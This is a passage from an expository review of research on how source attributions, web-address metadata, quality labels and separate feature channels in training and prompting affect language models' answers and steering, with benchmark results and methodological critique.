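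A credible source can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took questions that four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic had answered correctly and added a statement supporting a wrong option. The models switched to the wrong option far more often when the statement was attributed to an expert or a reference work than when it was presented as the user's own opinion. They also switched more often when the prompt described the source as more accurate in the past. These attributions were made up, but they still changed the models' answers, as a false claim to quote Wikipedia can.

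Confident wording also works differently when the prompt already contains a complete claim. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) cites several studies in which chat models agreed more readily with users who sounded certain or claimed authority. The prompts used by Zhou and colleagues contained no claim to agree with, so a confident phrase could affect only what the model predicted next.

The style of a document can affect a model's answers even when the prompt doesn't name the source. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) gave models a document about invented events and asked questions that the document could answer. Depending on the model, 70% to 85% of answers were correct when the document was written as an encyclopedia entry, and 37% to 62% when it was written as a social media post. The models may have given more weight to the encyclopedia entry, but encyclopedia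 entries also tend to state facts more plainly, which makes the answer easier to find. Presenting the same sentences once as an encyclopedia entry and once as a post would separate the two explanations.

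## Web addresses attached to training text

When a prompt contains "according to Wikipedia", a base model can use only what it has learned about that name from ordinary pages. Developers can make the connection between a source and its text easier to learn by writing the source above every training document. Keskar and colleagues started this line of work in 2019 with CTRL, whose control codes included the full web addresses of some of its training pages. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, developed the idea into a general method for training base models. Their example is web pages about Tim Cook, the head of Apple, which range from biographies to jokes that "Tim doesn't cook anymore". In ordinary training, the model receives only the text of each page, with no separate label for what kind of page it is.

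They call the method MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". Metadata is information about a document, such as its source, date or topic.

### How MeCo works

For the first 90% of training, the name of the website appears above each document:

```
URL: en.wikipedia.org

[text of the document]
```

The line names only the site, so every English Wikipedia article has the same one. The model reads this line but doesn't have to predict it, because the training loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) counts only the document's tokens. In early trials, also training the model to predict the address slightly lowered its test scores.

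During the last 10% of training, called the cooldown, the documents have no addresses. Without this stage, the model becomes too dependent on addresses. Gao and colleagues trained one model with addresses throughout and then tested it on ordinary prompts without them. It scored 28.8% on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, compared with 42.7% for a model trained without added addresses.

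The main MeCo model had 1.6 billion parameters and read 160 billion tokens of filtered web text. It averaged 56.7% on ten multiple-choice tests when each prompt included five solved examples and no web address. An ordinary model trained on the same amount of text averaged 55.7% and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo matched it with 33% less data.

### Adding an address to the prompt

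Gao and colleagues then added a made-up web address to the prompts for each test, such as `www.factquizmaster.com` for elementary science facts and `www.socialskillsassessment.com` for questions about social situations. They chose these names without trying alternatives, so the results don't have the problem of StarCoder's opening, which its developers selected by its score on the same benchmark.

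Adding web addresses to the prompt raised the ordinary model's average from 55.7% to 55.8% and the MeCo model's from 56.7% to 57.2%. The MeCo model's gain is one more correct answer per 200 questions. With an address, the MeCo model scored 1.5 percentage points higher than the ordinary model without one, but it already led by 1 point when neither prompt had an address.

The ordinary model's average hardly changed, but some of its individual scores did. The addresses raised its score by 1.9 points on TruthfulQA and by 1.3 on CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge, but lowered it by 1.3 on the easier science questions of ARC-Easy. The MeCo model's scores on these tests changed by almost the same amounts (up 1.6, up 1.4 and down 1.5). Changes this small could be chance, but the MeCo model's special training did not appear to make the addresses more useful on these three tests, and its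 extra gain came from the other seven.

Addresses made a larger difference when the prompt contained no solved examples. The table shows the MeCo model's scores with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia and reference site, and with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts.

| Address in the prompt | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
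| None | 54.7% | 48.4% | 43.2% | 69.6% |
| `boards.4chan.org` | 53.6% | 47.8% | 41.1% | 66.7% |
| `www.factmonster.com` | 60.9% | 52.4% | 45.7% | 70.7% |

These scores measure how often the model chose the right answer, so a more polished style can't explain them. The Fact Monster address may still have worked mainly by indicating what kind of text to expect. On CommonsenseQA, five solved examples without an address raised the score from 54.7% to 63.8%, and the address alone gave about two thirds of that gain. Solved examples indicate that the text is a quiz with correct answers, and the name of a trivia site probably does much the same. That would also explain why addresses added so little to prompts that already had examples.

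Fact Monster is more careful than 4chan, but it is also much more like a quiz. A useful control would be the address of a careful site without quizzes, such as a scientific society's. If that address helped as much as Fact Monster's, the model would seem to be responding to the quality of the source. The 4chan address lowered scores by at most 2.9 points, so even a very unsuitable source left most of the model's knowledge available.

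### A Wikipedia address and toxic text

Gao and colleagues also tested whether an address could make a model's writing less toxic. They had each model write 4,096 short texts from only the marker that begins a document, then another set from only `en.wikipedia.org`. A classifier trained on nearly two million human-labelled comments rated the texts for toxicity. The Wikipedia address lowered the average toxicity of both models' texts, especially the MeCo model's.

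The ordinary model's response makes sense, because Wikipedia addresses are common in ordinary training text. Encyclopedia entries contain few insults, whereas a text with no context could be the start of any web page, including an argument or a violent story. But the result isn't evidence about correctness, because an article full of wrong dates would still get a low toxicity score.

### Why invented addresses can work

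No site called `factquizmaster.com` existed, so the MeCo model can't have learned anything about its quality. But the model processes an address in pieces, and its training data included many other site names that contain "fact" or "quiz". Under the mixture formula, those words are evidence for a class of page even if the exact name is new. An invented address therefore works more like a short description of the wanted text than a reference to a source.

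CTRL had already shown how much a model can infer from the words and numbers in a web address. Keskar and colleagues gave it made-up CNN addresses about a US president meeting a British prime minister. The model wrote about George W. Bush when the address contained the year 2007, and about Donald Trump when it contained 2018. Such a cue has limits, since the 2007 address was dated 20 September but the article had Bush meeting Tony Blair, who had left office that June.

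The evidence that invented addresses improve answers is weaker than the MeCo paper's introduction suggests. The introduction attributes a six-point gain on commonsense questions, asked without examples, to the invented address `factquizmaster.com`, but the results table lists that gain under `factmonster.com`, a real site. The remaining evidence for invented addresses is the average gain of half a point.

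### Grouping pages by source

In a further experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced each site's name with a random string, such as `7dsjuj3a-olp0`, and used the same string for all pages from that site. A model trained this way also averaged 56.7% on prompts without an address, so marking which pages came from the same site was enough to produce the training benefit, even without meaningful names.

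The meaning of the addresses still matters for prompting. A user of the model trained with random strings could look up the string for Fact Monster and perhaps get a similar effect, but couldn't make up a new string that worked, because no part of it would resemble anything in the training data. Readable names let a model apply what it has learned about many sites to one that wasn't in its training data.

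Other versions of the label show how specific the grouping has to be. Using only the last part of the site's name, such as `org`, gave an average of 56.2%, about half the benefit. Full page addresses gave 56.8%. Keeping the names of the most common sites and marking the rest "unknown" gave 56.3% or 56.4%, so the names of small sites must have helped too. Short topic descriptions written by another language model, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6%, so grouping pages by content also helps, though writing the descriptions took about as much computing as training the model.

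Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may learn which sources are most useful and prioritise them, or the labels may only help it organise the training text, regardless of quality. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had found evidence for the first explanation by training models on invented biographies, which gave facts such as a person's birth date, university and employer. One eighth of the training text covered a limited group of people, and each fact about them appeared 100 times. The rest was "junk" biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million people, so the same person rarely appeared twice.

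The junk cut the useful knowledge a model could store for its size by a factor of 20. Putting one special token at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two. The token had no meaning at the start of training, so the models must have learned that the facts after it were worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li expect `wikipedia.org` to do the same for Wikipedia articles.

However, the junk biographies were as accurate as the useful ones, since both described invented people in the same kinds of sentences. They differed in how often their facts were repeated. The experiment shows that a label can help a model identify facts that will come up again, which isn't quite the same as identifying a reliable source. On the real web, careful sources probably repeat each other's facts more often than careless ones do, but popular myths are often repeated too.

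### Addresses, quality scores and topics

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared three kinds of label. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, and 90% of the text had a label above it. The label was the page's full web address, a score for its educational value, or its topic and format, such as "Health" and "Knowledge Article". Unlike Gao and colleagues, they mixed the unlabelled text in throughout training.

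Only the addresses made training more efficient. With five solved examples and no label in the prompt, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8% on nine tests, and the ordinary model averaged 46.7%. The model trained with addresses had matched the ordinary model after only 60 billion tokens. The model trained with quality scores averaged 46.6%, and the one trained with topics averaged 46.7%. Combining addresses with either of the other labels removed the benefit.

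Fan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the MeCo result. Their version, with addresses first and a cooldown at the end, did no better than the ordinary model. They used different training text and testing software, which may explain the discrepancy, but their result still makes the exact size of MeCo's benefit uncertain.

Supplying a suitable label in the prompt slightly raised the average scores of all three models trained with labels, from 47.8% to 48.3% with addresses, from 46.7% to 47.5% with topics, and from 46.6% to 47.0% with a quality score of 5. So topic labels did not make training more efficient, but supplying one in the prompt could still make answers slightly more accurate.

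*Beyond URLs*, a later paper from the same laboratory, found that topic labels can help training if they are specific enough. The earlier labels had 576 possible combinations of topic and format. Labels that a language model wrote in its own words for each page raised the average to 47.3%, compared with 47.7% for full addresses in the same tests. More finely graded scores also helped. The site's name alone gave 47.2% and the rest of the address 46.9%, both below the full address, so each part contributed something the other lacked.

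The researchers also tried putting labels at the end of documents and training the model to predict them. Detailed topic labels worked equally well in either position, while addresses gave only 46.8% at the end. A label at the end can't affect how the model processes the document before it, so training with labels must help partly by training the model to infer what kind of text came before. Even adding the same five meaningless new tokens to nearly every document raised the average to 47.1%, so some of the benefit of labels in training may have little to do with the information in them.

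### Making a label's effect stronger

Fan and colleagues used topic labels mainly for steering, which means changing what a model writes about and how. They also strengthened the effect of a label by comparing the model's predictions with and without it. If c is the label and t is the text so far, the adjusted probability of the next token x is

p_adjusted(x) ∝ p(x|t) × [p(x|t,c) / p(x|t)]^γ

The symbol ∝ means that the results must be scaled to add up to 1. With γ = 1, the formula gives the usual prediction with the label in the prompt. A higher γ exaggerates the label's effect. If a word has a probability of 2% without the label and 4% with it, then γ = 1.5, the value used in most of the tests, raises its weight before scaling to about 5.7%.

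GPT-4o rated continuations of 50 prompts about health and 50 about history from 1 to 10. For the model trained with topics, the exaggerated topic label raised the average rating from 8.01 to 9.07 on health and from 5.35 to 7.15 on history. For the model trained with addresses, an exaggerated address raised the average from 8.19 to 8.70 on health and from 5.70 to 6.73 on history. Simply putting the address in the prompt made almost no difference.

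The ratings combine correctness with coherence, plausibility and relevance, so they can rise without the text becoming more accurate. They are also noisy. Fan and colleagues tested the ordinary model without any label three times on history, and its average ratings were 4.88, 5.19 and 5.52.

The paper's sample texts show that strong steering can make a model less accurate. With a label for fashion blogs and γ set to 2, the model continued a sentence about why Julius Caesar was assassinated with "of his taste in makeup". The error was subtler when the prompt contained the address of Medical Xpress, a medical news site, and the words "Paris is known for". The model listed insulin and X-rays among medical discoveries made in Paris. The address made the text sound informed, but insulin was discovered in Toronto and X-rays in Würzburg.

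### When the prompt is too short

The model that Fan and colleagues trained with addresses beat the ordinary model when the prompt had five examples, but not when it had none (46.9% against 46.7%). Experiments with artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* show how large this effect of prompt length can be. The researchers built 32 grammars from five choices, each between two sets of rules. Half of the training sentences had a header that revealed none, some or all of the choices. The models then completed sentences without a header, and the table gives the percentage that were grammatical.

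| Choices revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| 1 of 5 | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| 3 of 5 | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| All 5 | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

When prompts were five tokens long, the models trained with detailed headers failed almost completely. With longer prompts, partial headers gave the best results. Headers that revealed everything were never much better than no headers, and were often worse. Real web pages are a far less extreme case, because a few words of English are enough to write a grammatical sentence about almost anything.

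This finding affects how to read the Fact Monster result. Gao and colleagues measured the effect of that address only in the MeCo model and only on prompts without solved examples, where training with addresses might have left the model weaker. Some of the 6.2 points on CommonsenseQA could therefore come from restoring information the model had learned to rely on. The cooldown should have reduced this weakness, but only the ordinary model's score on the same prompts would show whether any of it remained.

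### How much the special training matters

To test fairly whether a model has to see a cue in training, researchers need to train models with and without the cue, then prompt each model both with and without it. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) did this with labels for place. The researchers trained models on English-language news, either plain or with the page's web address, country and continent above each article. They then asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures. They asked each question twice, naming a different country in the prompt each time, and counted a success if the model's preference moved towards the right answer both times.

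When the prompt was labeled with the country, a one-billion-parameter model trained without such labels succeeded on 6.04% of the questions, and one trained with them succeeded on 7.78%. For three-billion-parameter models, the rates were 21.36% and 24.13%. So most of the label's benefit came without special training, and tripling the model's size raised the success rate much more than training it on labels did.

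The table lists these results alongside those from Gao and colleagues and the ratings from Fan and colleagues, who used the web addresses of Medical Xpress for health and the Encyclopaedia Britannica for history.

| Test | Ordinary model, no cue | Ordinary model, cue | Trained model, no cue | Trained model, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten multiple-choice tests | 55.7% | 55.8% | 56.7% | 57.2% |
| Answers by country, 1 billion parameters | 0% | 6.04% | 0% | 7.78% |
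| Answers by country, 3 billion parameters | 0% | 21.36% | 0% | 24.13% |
| Health texts, rating out of 10 | 7.98 | 7.79 | 8.19 | 8.14 |
| History texts, rating out of 10 | 4.88 | 5.60 | 5.70 | 5.80 |

The zeros in the country tests occur only because the two prompts are identical without the country, so the model's answer can't change.

The country label probably worked well in the ordinary models because it supplied, in ordinary words, a fact missing from the question. A model trained on text about Japan and Canada can use "Japan" even if it never saw the word in a header. The name of a quiz site adds no such fact, so it can help only if the model associates that kind of site with correct answers, and special training seems to strengthen this association slightly. For a model trained on plain text, details that narrow down the right answer are therefore more useful in the header than a reputable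 address.

Castillo and colleagues built a model that receives new labels for each short segment of a document, to keep a label from losing influence as the text below it grows. The labels come from a list of 844 features of the upcoming text, and they enter through a separate channel that the text can't alter. This requires a different kind of model, so a user couldn't add it to an existing one through the prompt.

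Developers have also begun to use readable labels in large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes starting each training text with a line that gives its type (such as code, book, paper or web page), language, domain and source. In principle, a user could start a prompt with a similar line. But most people use instruction-tuned models, and Gao and colleagues didn't study how instruction tuning interacts with learned addresses.

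## Quality ratings attached to training text

A web address gives a text's origin, and the model has to learn which origins go with good text. Developers can also rate the text directly and attach the rating. Fan and colleagues did this with scores for educational value, but including the top score in the prompt hardly improved their model's answers. One reason may be that the training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. *Beyond URLs* explains that this collection keeps only pages that score at least 3 out of 5. A model trained on it never sees low-rated text, so it has less chance to learn what the ratings mean.

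Other researchers have rated bad text as well as good and trained on both.

### Good and bad labels on every sentence

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, labelled sentences and lines of code as "good" or "bad". They trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens each. There were three tasks, each with an automatic scorer:

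- For toxicity, a classifier estimated the probability that a sentence was rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion.
- For personal data, a program counted things like names, addresses and phone numbers.
- For Python style, another program counted violations of PEP 8, the language's official style guide, which mostly covers matters like spacing and line length.

Ordinary training maximises the log probability of the text. Conditional training maximises the log probability of the text and its labels together:

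log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th sentence or line, and cᵢ is its label, which is "good" if the scorer's rating of xᵢ reaches a chosen threshold and "bad" if it doesn't. The expression can be split into a sum:

Σᵢ [log p(cᵢ | all earlier labels and text) + log p(xᵢ | all earlier labels and text, cᵢ)]

The first term trains the model to predict how good the next sentence will be, which p(q|c) represents in the mixture formula. The second trains it to write text that fits a label. Because of the first term, a model that chose its own labels would tend to write "bad" after a run of bad lines. To prevent this, Korbak and colleagues started each text with "good" and set the probability of "bad" to zero while the model wrote.

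Labelling each sentence worked substantially better than putting one label at the top of the document, perhaps because a label loses influence as more text follows it. In the Python task, the model could also write a new "good" label before every line, and the researchers deleted these labels afterwards.

### Less toxic text, but not better programs

Korbak and colleagues measured toxicity by having each model write 4,096 short texts. They gave the ordinary model no prompt and the model trained with labels only the "good" label. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the model trained with labels, which is 92% lower. The classifier that scored these texts had also labelled the training data, so the model trained with labels may have learned to write some kinds of toxic text that the classifier misses.

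The labels also worked fairly well when the text below them was chosen to provoke offensive continuations. The researchers used another language model to search for such openings. With the most effective openings found for each model, toxicity scores averaged 0.96 for the ordinary model's continuations and 0.16 for the labelled model's. But the labelled model's scores rose throughout the ten rounds of searching without levelling off, so the text could still partly override the label.

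Conditional training gave the lowest scores for toxicity and personal data. Filtering, which means discarding the documents with poor average scores and training repeatedly on the rest, worked best for Python style. But in the personal data and Python tasks, filtering moved the model's predictions further from those of GPT-3 or Codex than any other method did, which Korbak and colleagues took as a sign of lost ability.

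Conditional training mostly avoided that loss on ordinary language. The labelled models were slightly better than the ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage, and nearly matched them on a set of language-understanding tests after further training. But on HumanEval, the only test of whether programs worked, the ordinary model did better than the one with style labels. Only filtering caught up with it, on the share of problems solved within 100 attempts.

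The style labels did not specifically train the model to write correct programs, because how neatly a line is spaced doesn't determine whether it works. Placing labels between lines may also have made the code harder to learn from. The scorer for personal data has a similar limitation. It counted the names of people, places and organisations, so a model can lower the score by writing vaguer text.

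Labelling text throughout training worked better than adding labels late. When Korbak and colleagues used labels from the start, the model's output contained about one item of personal data per 770 characters. The rate was about one per 560 characters when they introduced labels halfway through training, and about one per 430 when they introduced them for the last tenth. They suggest that learning good behaviour from the beginning is easier than learning bad behaviour and then unlearning it.

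Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), treats alignment as Bayesian inference, in which developers start from a base model and condition it on evidence about what people prefer. They can do this by training on human ratings, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, or by attaching labels to the text used in pretraining.

### A judge's rating above each document

Each scorer in that study checked one narrow property. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the chip company NVIDIA, used a language model to rate documents much more broadly. They call the method Introspective Training.

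They rated the documents with Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It scored each document from 1 to 5 on five axes: writing style, expertise, educational value, density and accuracy of facts, and efficiency (how concise the text was). It then gave an overall score and a critique of one or two sentences. The researchers turned the overall score into one of five labels: "low", "medium-low", "medium", "medium-high" or "high". In training, either this label or the critique appeared above the document, and the model being trained learned to predict it along with the text.

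Correctness is only part of one axis. The judge also had no answer key, whereas the site that supplied AlphaCode's correctness tags did. Two published examples show how much other factors affected the ratings. One document correctly worked out which of four statements about Los Angeles and California were true, but got a 3 because the material was basic. Another tried to simplify a fraction without knowing its denominator, and got a 4 overall and a 5 for facts.

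For the main experiment, the researchers trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch on about 106 billion tokens. They labelled only two collections of maths and code, which made up about 22% of the training text. The table compares this model, prompted with a label, to one trained on the same text without labels. GSM8K contains school maths word problems, MATH contains competition problems, and MBPP contains short programming tasks. The last four tests are multiple choice.

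| Test | Ordinary training | Training with labels |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| MATH | 42.2% | 53.9% |
| HumanEval | 32.8% | 37.7% |
| MBPP | 50.2% | 58.4% |
| MMLU | 40.4% | 42.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.6% | 24.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 58.1% | 56.1% |
| RACE | 65.6% | 65.8% |
| Average | 43.1% | 48.7% |

These gains are much larger than any from web addresses, and most are on tests where the model has to write out a solution. The average gain on multiple-choice tests was only 1.3 percentage points. This may help explain why Fan and colleagues found so little, since they used mostly multiple-choice tests. A label can change how a model works through a problem, but the model has less to work through when it only has to choose among given answers.

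### Most of the gain came from the label in the prompt

A second experiment separates the effect of training from the effect of the prompt. Cui and colleagues took a 7.5-billion-parameter model already trained on 95 billion tokens, trained it further on the same mixture with labels, and then tested it with each label and with no label.

| Label in the prompt | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average of eight tests |
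|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 37.6% | 37.3% | 52.1% | 46.8% |
| Low | 21.2% | 36.3% | 38.4% | 61.5% | 46.6% |
| Medium-low | 32.4% | 43.5% | 46.5% | 61.5% | 50.4% |
| Medium | 39.9% | 49.7% | 46.8% | 61.3% | 52.2% |
| Medium-high | 41.2% | 51.6% | 50.5% | 59.9% | 53.1% |
| High | 43.9% | 46.6% | 42.8% | 59.4% | 51.7% |
| Ordinary model | 29.7% | 39.6% | 37.2% | 52.5% | 46.8% |

When the prompt had no label, the trained model had the same average as the ordinary model. Rating the training text gave users a way to ask for better work, but it did not seem to make the model more capable in general. With the web addresses in MeCo, by contrast, most of the benefit remained when the prompt had no address.

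GSM8K gives the clearest evidence that a quality label can make answers more correct. The score rose with every step up in the label and more than doubled between "low" and "high". A more polished style can't explain the gain, because the test checks the final number. The score without a label fell between those for "low" and "medium-low", as the mixture formula predicts for a model that has to guess the document's quality. The judge rewarded step-by-step explanations, so the better labels may have worked partly by getting the model to show its working. That would still be a real improvement, but a user might get the same gain by asking for the steps.

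On MBPP, by contrast, every label raised the score by 7 to 9 points, and "low" did as well as any, so the label's meaning hardly mattered. Most of the text in the code collections the model had just been trained on was labeled, so a programming task without a label may have been unfamiliar. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* found the same kind of weakness in models given short prompts without their usual headers.

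That weakness complicates the comparison with the ordinary model. Labelled training may have improved the model's general ability, and the missing label may then have cancelled out the gain. MeCo reduced this problem by leaving out the addresses at the end of training, and Korbak and colleagues left 1% of sentences unlabelled for a similar reason. Leaving half of the documents in the two rated collections unlabelled would be a fairer control.

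### How the researchers chose the label

The "medium-high" label gives the best average, which would be hard to guess from the label names. Cui and colleagues found it by trying every label on the same tests used for the reported scores, and they report the scores from the best one. They made a matching choice for the ordinary model by trying it with each label and with none, which makes the comparison fairer. But picking the best of several scores still helps the model trained with labels more, because labels affect it much more than they affect the ordinary model.

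In the experiment above, the choice of label makes little difference. A user who asked for "high" would get an average of 51.7%, 4.9 points above the ordinary model, while the best label would gain 6.3 points. The choice matters far more in another experiment, in which the researchers trained one copy of the model further on maths alone and another on code alone.

| Test | Ordinary model | "High" label | Best label |
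|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.9% | 49.4% | 52.1% (medium) |
| MATH | 38.9% | 48.5% | 49.0% (medium-high) |
| HumanEval | 35.6% | 36.0% | 44.8% (medium-low) |
| MBPP | 49.6% | 50.3% | 60.6% (medium-low) |

Asking for "high" quality gives most of the reported gain on maths but almost none on code, where the 9-point gain on HumanEval depends on asking for "medium-low". A developer could use a separate set of problems to find the label that works best. But the label would then be a setting to tune, and the result would not support the idea that asking a model for better code gets better code.

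The gain on HumanEval also came mostly from programs that no longer crashed. Without a label, 14.7% of the programs failed because they used an undefined name, compared with 3.1% under "medium-low". The share that ran but gave a wrong answer rose slightly, from 42.7% to 45.2%. Of the programs that either passed or gave a wrong answer, about 47% passed without a label and 50% under "medium-low". The improvement resembles StarCoder's, much of which may have come from filling in blanks.

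### Why "high" worked badly for code

Cui and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results with "high". Only about 3.5% of the code got the top rating, and that code tended to follow templates. The judge's criteria were also meant for general prose, and they suspect that it gave high ratings to code that was merely conventional and tidy.

The model's programs fit this explanation. With "high" in the prompt, its answers to MBPP's short exercises averaged 1,474 characters, compared with 915 for "medium-low". They were also more likely to import outside libraries that the testing system didn't have, which caused 11.7% of them to fail, compared with 4.1% for "medium-low". Using a library is often sensible in a professional project.

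A larger failure led the researchers to change the test. MBPP normally gives a description and an example call, such as `find_Volume(10,8,6)`, and the model writes the whole function. In that form, the "high" label cut the score of the model trained on the general mixture from 49.6% to 21.8%. In 58% of its programs, the model used longer, more professional function names, such as `calculate_triangular_prism_volume`, so the tests failed because they called the function by the name in the example.

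Cui and colleagues treated this as a fault in the test. They added the first line of the function to the prompt, which fixed the name, and the score with "high" became 59.4%, compared with 52.1% without a label. All their other MBPP results use this prompt. The change is reasonable for measuring whether a model can program, but the original prompt did show the name the user needed. The label made the model favor the usual style of good code over what the task required.

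### Critiques in place of labels

The written critiques led to a higher average than the labels on the general mixture (55.7% compared with 53.1%). The GSM8K score rose from 41.2% to 59.5%, but the MATH score fell from 51.6% to 46.5%.

To choose a critique for the prompt, Cui and colleagues had Claude look through the training critiques and write representative ones for each level of quality. They added short versions such as "High quality content" and then tried all 50 on the tests. There were ten times as many candidate critiques as labels, so the best critique's score is more likely to be partly due to luck.

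The same 50 were available for the ordinary model, whose results are the most useful here for anyone prompting an existing base model. Its documents in this training had no critiques above them, yet its score rose from 39.6% to 48.7% on MATH and from 37.2% to 46.0% on HumanEval. On MATH it did better than the model trained with critiques. It gained nothing on GSM8K, and its average over the eight tests rose from 46.8% to 49.6%.

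So a sentence about a document's quality can help a model without special training, at least on some tests. These scores come from the best of many attempts, so a user who wrote one sentence of praise would probably gain less. The winning sentence may not have been praise, because the candidates included "Poor quality content" and several critiques of mediocre work. Testing whether the praise itself matters would require comparing all the favourable critiques with all the unfavourable ones.

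### Labels late in training, and filtering again

The method also helped versions of a stronger 12-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 12 or 18 trillion tokens. Further training on code raised the 12-trillion-token version's HumanEval score from 43.8% to 55.2% without labels and to 65.8% with them.

At 18 trillion tokens, extra training on maths text lowered the model's scores on both maths tests, though labels reduced the loss. Its GSM8K score fell from 92.1% to 78.3% without labels and to 87.5% with them. Its MATH score fell from 77.6% to 66.1% without labels and to 69.6% with them.

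The gains were much smaller after fine-tuning on conversations and worked solutions, with a quality label in the system message. Average scores rose from 36.5% to 37.7%, from 49.2% to 50.0% and from 43.7% to 45.4% on three sets of training data. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the data, which developers had already selected for quality, so the labels had less variation to indicate. The labelled model started this stage about six points ahead because of its earlier training, so most of that lead must have disappeared or stopped mattering on the new tests.

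For the third set, the researchers tried rating more carefully. They had the judge compare two examples at a time and told it to verify the final answers. Each example took part in seven comparisons. This raised the average slightly, from 45.4% to 46.1%, which suggests that better judging makes a label more useful.

They also tested whether a developer should delete the worse text. Models trained on maths from the top three quality levels did better than models trained on the top one or two, and training only on the top level eventually lowered the scores, apparently because the same small set of text was repeated too often. This doesn't necessarily contradict Korbak and colleagues, who found filtering better for Python, because every model in this test had labels. The test shows that labelled medium-quality text is worth keeping, but it doesn't compare labels with plain filtering. The amount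 of good text left after filtering probably matters too, since a developer with plenty of it loses little by discarding the rest.

### When the text contradicts the label

*Introspective X Training* tests its labels only above clean problems, so it doesn't cover the hard case for the label proposed in the Codex paper, where "high" would appear above three buggy functions.

Castillo and colleagues built Mancelle-3B, a model with a separate channel for labels, to handle such conflicts. An encoder reads a list of features that the next passage should have, and a decoder reads the text so far and writes the passage. The decoder can use the encoder's output at every layer, but the encoder receives nothing from the decoder, so the text can't change how the model represents the features.

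In an ordinary model, whoever writes the context c controls the weights p(q|c) in the mixture formula. Once the model has generated a few paragraphs, its own output also affects them. Supplying the class q through the encoder removes these weights and leaves only p(y|q,c).

That expression still includes the context. Bad code in the file can't lead such a model to treat the requested label as wrong, but the model still has to continue from that code. If an earlier function returns the wrong value, even a carefully written new function that calls it will go wrong.

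A separate channel is useful only if the model uses it. Castillo and colleagues express this with entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. Let C be the context, Y the next passage and F its features. The lowest average loss any model can reach is H(Y|C) without the features and H(Y|C,F) with them. The difference is the information the features add beyond the context. If the context makes the features obvious, this difference is close to zero, so using the channel barely lowers the loss and training does not push the model to use it.

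The same reasoning applies to ordinary quality labels. After several paragraphs of a good document, a model hardly needs a label to tell that the document is good. It can learn to ignore the label from then on, and then the label won't help it recover when the text turns bad.

To fix this, they cut the training documents into passages of roughly a hundred words and swapped the continuations at 15% of the joins. A page about gardening might continue with a passage about tax law, and only the features would indicate the change in advance. This taught the model to follow the features when they conflicted with the preceding text. It also addresses the worry about a label that a model has only seen above good code, because here the model saw many examples where the features and the text conflicted.

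### Steering strength and resistance

The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. Castillo and colleagues ran their training text through Google's Gemma 3 model with a sparse autoencoder attached. They discarded unclear features and grouped similar ones, which left 844 units, each with a description in words. Every passage came with a list of active units and a list of inactive ones.

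To test the steering, the researchers had the model answer general instructions while bringing in an unrelated subject, such as connections in electrical circuits. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave each answer two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how clearly the subject appeared and one for fluency. The researchers then added text that opposed the steering to the prompts and measured how much of the subject score remained. Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3 are instruction-tuned models of about the same size that were trained on at least 20 times as much text, and Pythia is an older base model.

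| Model and method | Subject | Fluency | Subject score kept under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, features taken from example texts | 1.31 | 0.97 | 92% |
| Mancelle-3B, features taken from a one-sentence description | 1.14 | 0.93 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction in the prompt | 1.19 | 1.57 | 26% |
| SmolLM3-3B, instruction in the prompt | 1.21 | 1.45 | 19% |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned to follow such instructions | 1.61 | 1.08 | 85% |

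The separate channel steered about as strongly as an instruction to Qwen2.5 or SmolLM3, and it was far harder to cancel. The model's prose was less fluent, as expected given that it had much less training.

The result for Pythia shows that a model can also learn to keep following an instruction in its prompt. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia on the steered conversations they had made for Mancelle, and its score stayed above Mancelle's even under this pressure. In a harder test, however, Pythia lost 21 of the 47 subjects it had been steering successfully, while Mancelle lost 2 of 37.

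A smaller experiment gives a fairer comparison. The researchers trained two models of about 400 million parameters on the same data, one with a separate channel and one ordinary model. After the various kinds of pressure, the model with the channel scored between 1.25 and 1.50 for the subject, while the ordinary model never scored above 0.83. The advantage therefore comes from the design and training method, not just from the choice of models to compare.

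The channel doesn't protect steering from interventions on the model's internal activity, which weakened it about as much as they weakened other methods. When the user sets no features, the model predicts them from the text, so the context can still influence the model through them.

### Subjects are easier to steer than quality

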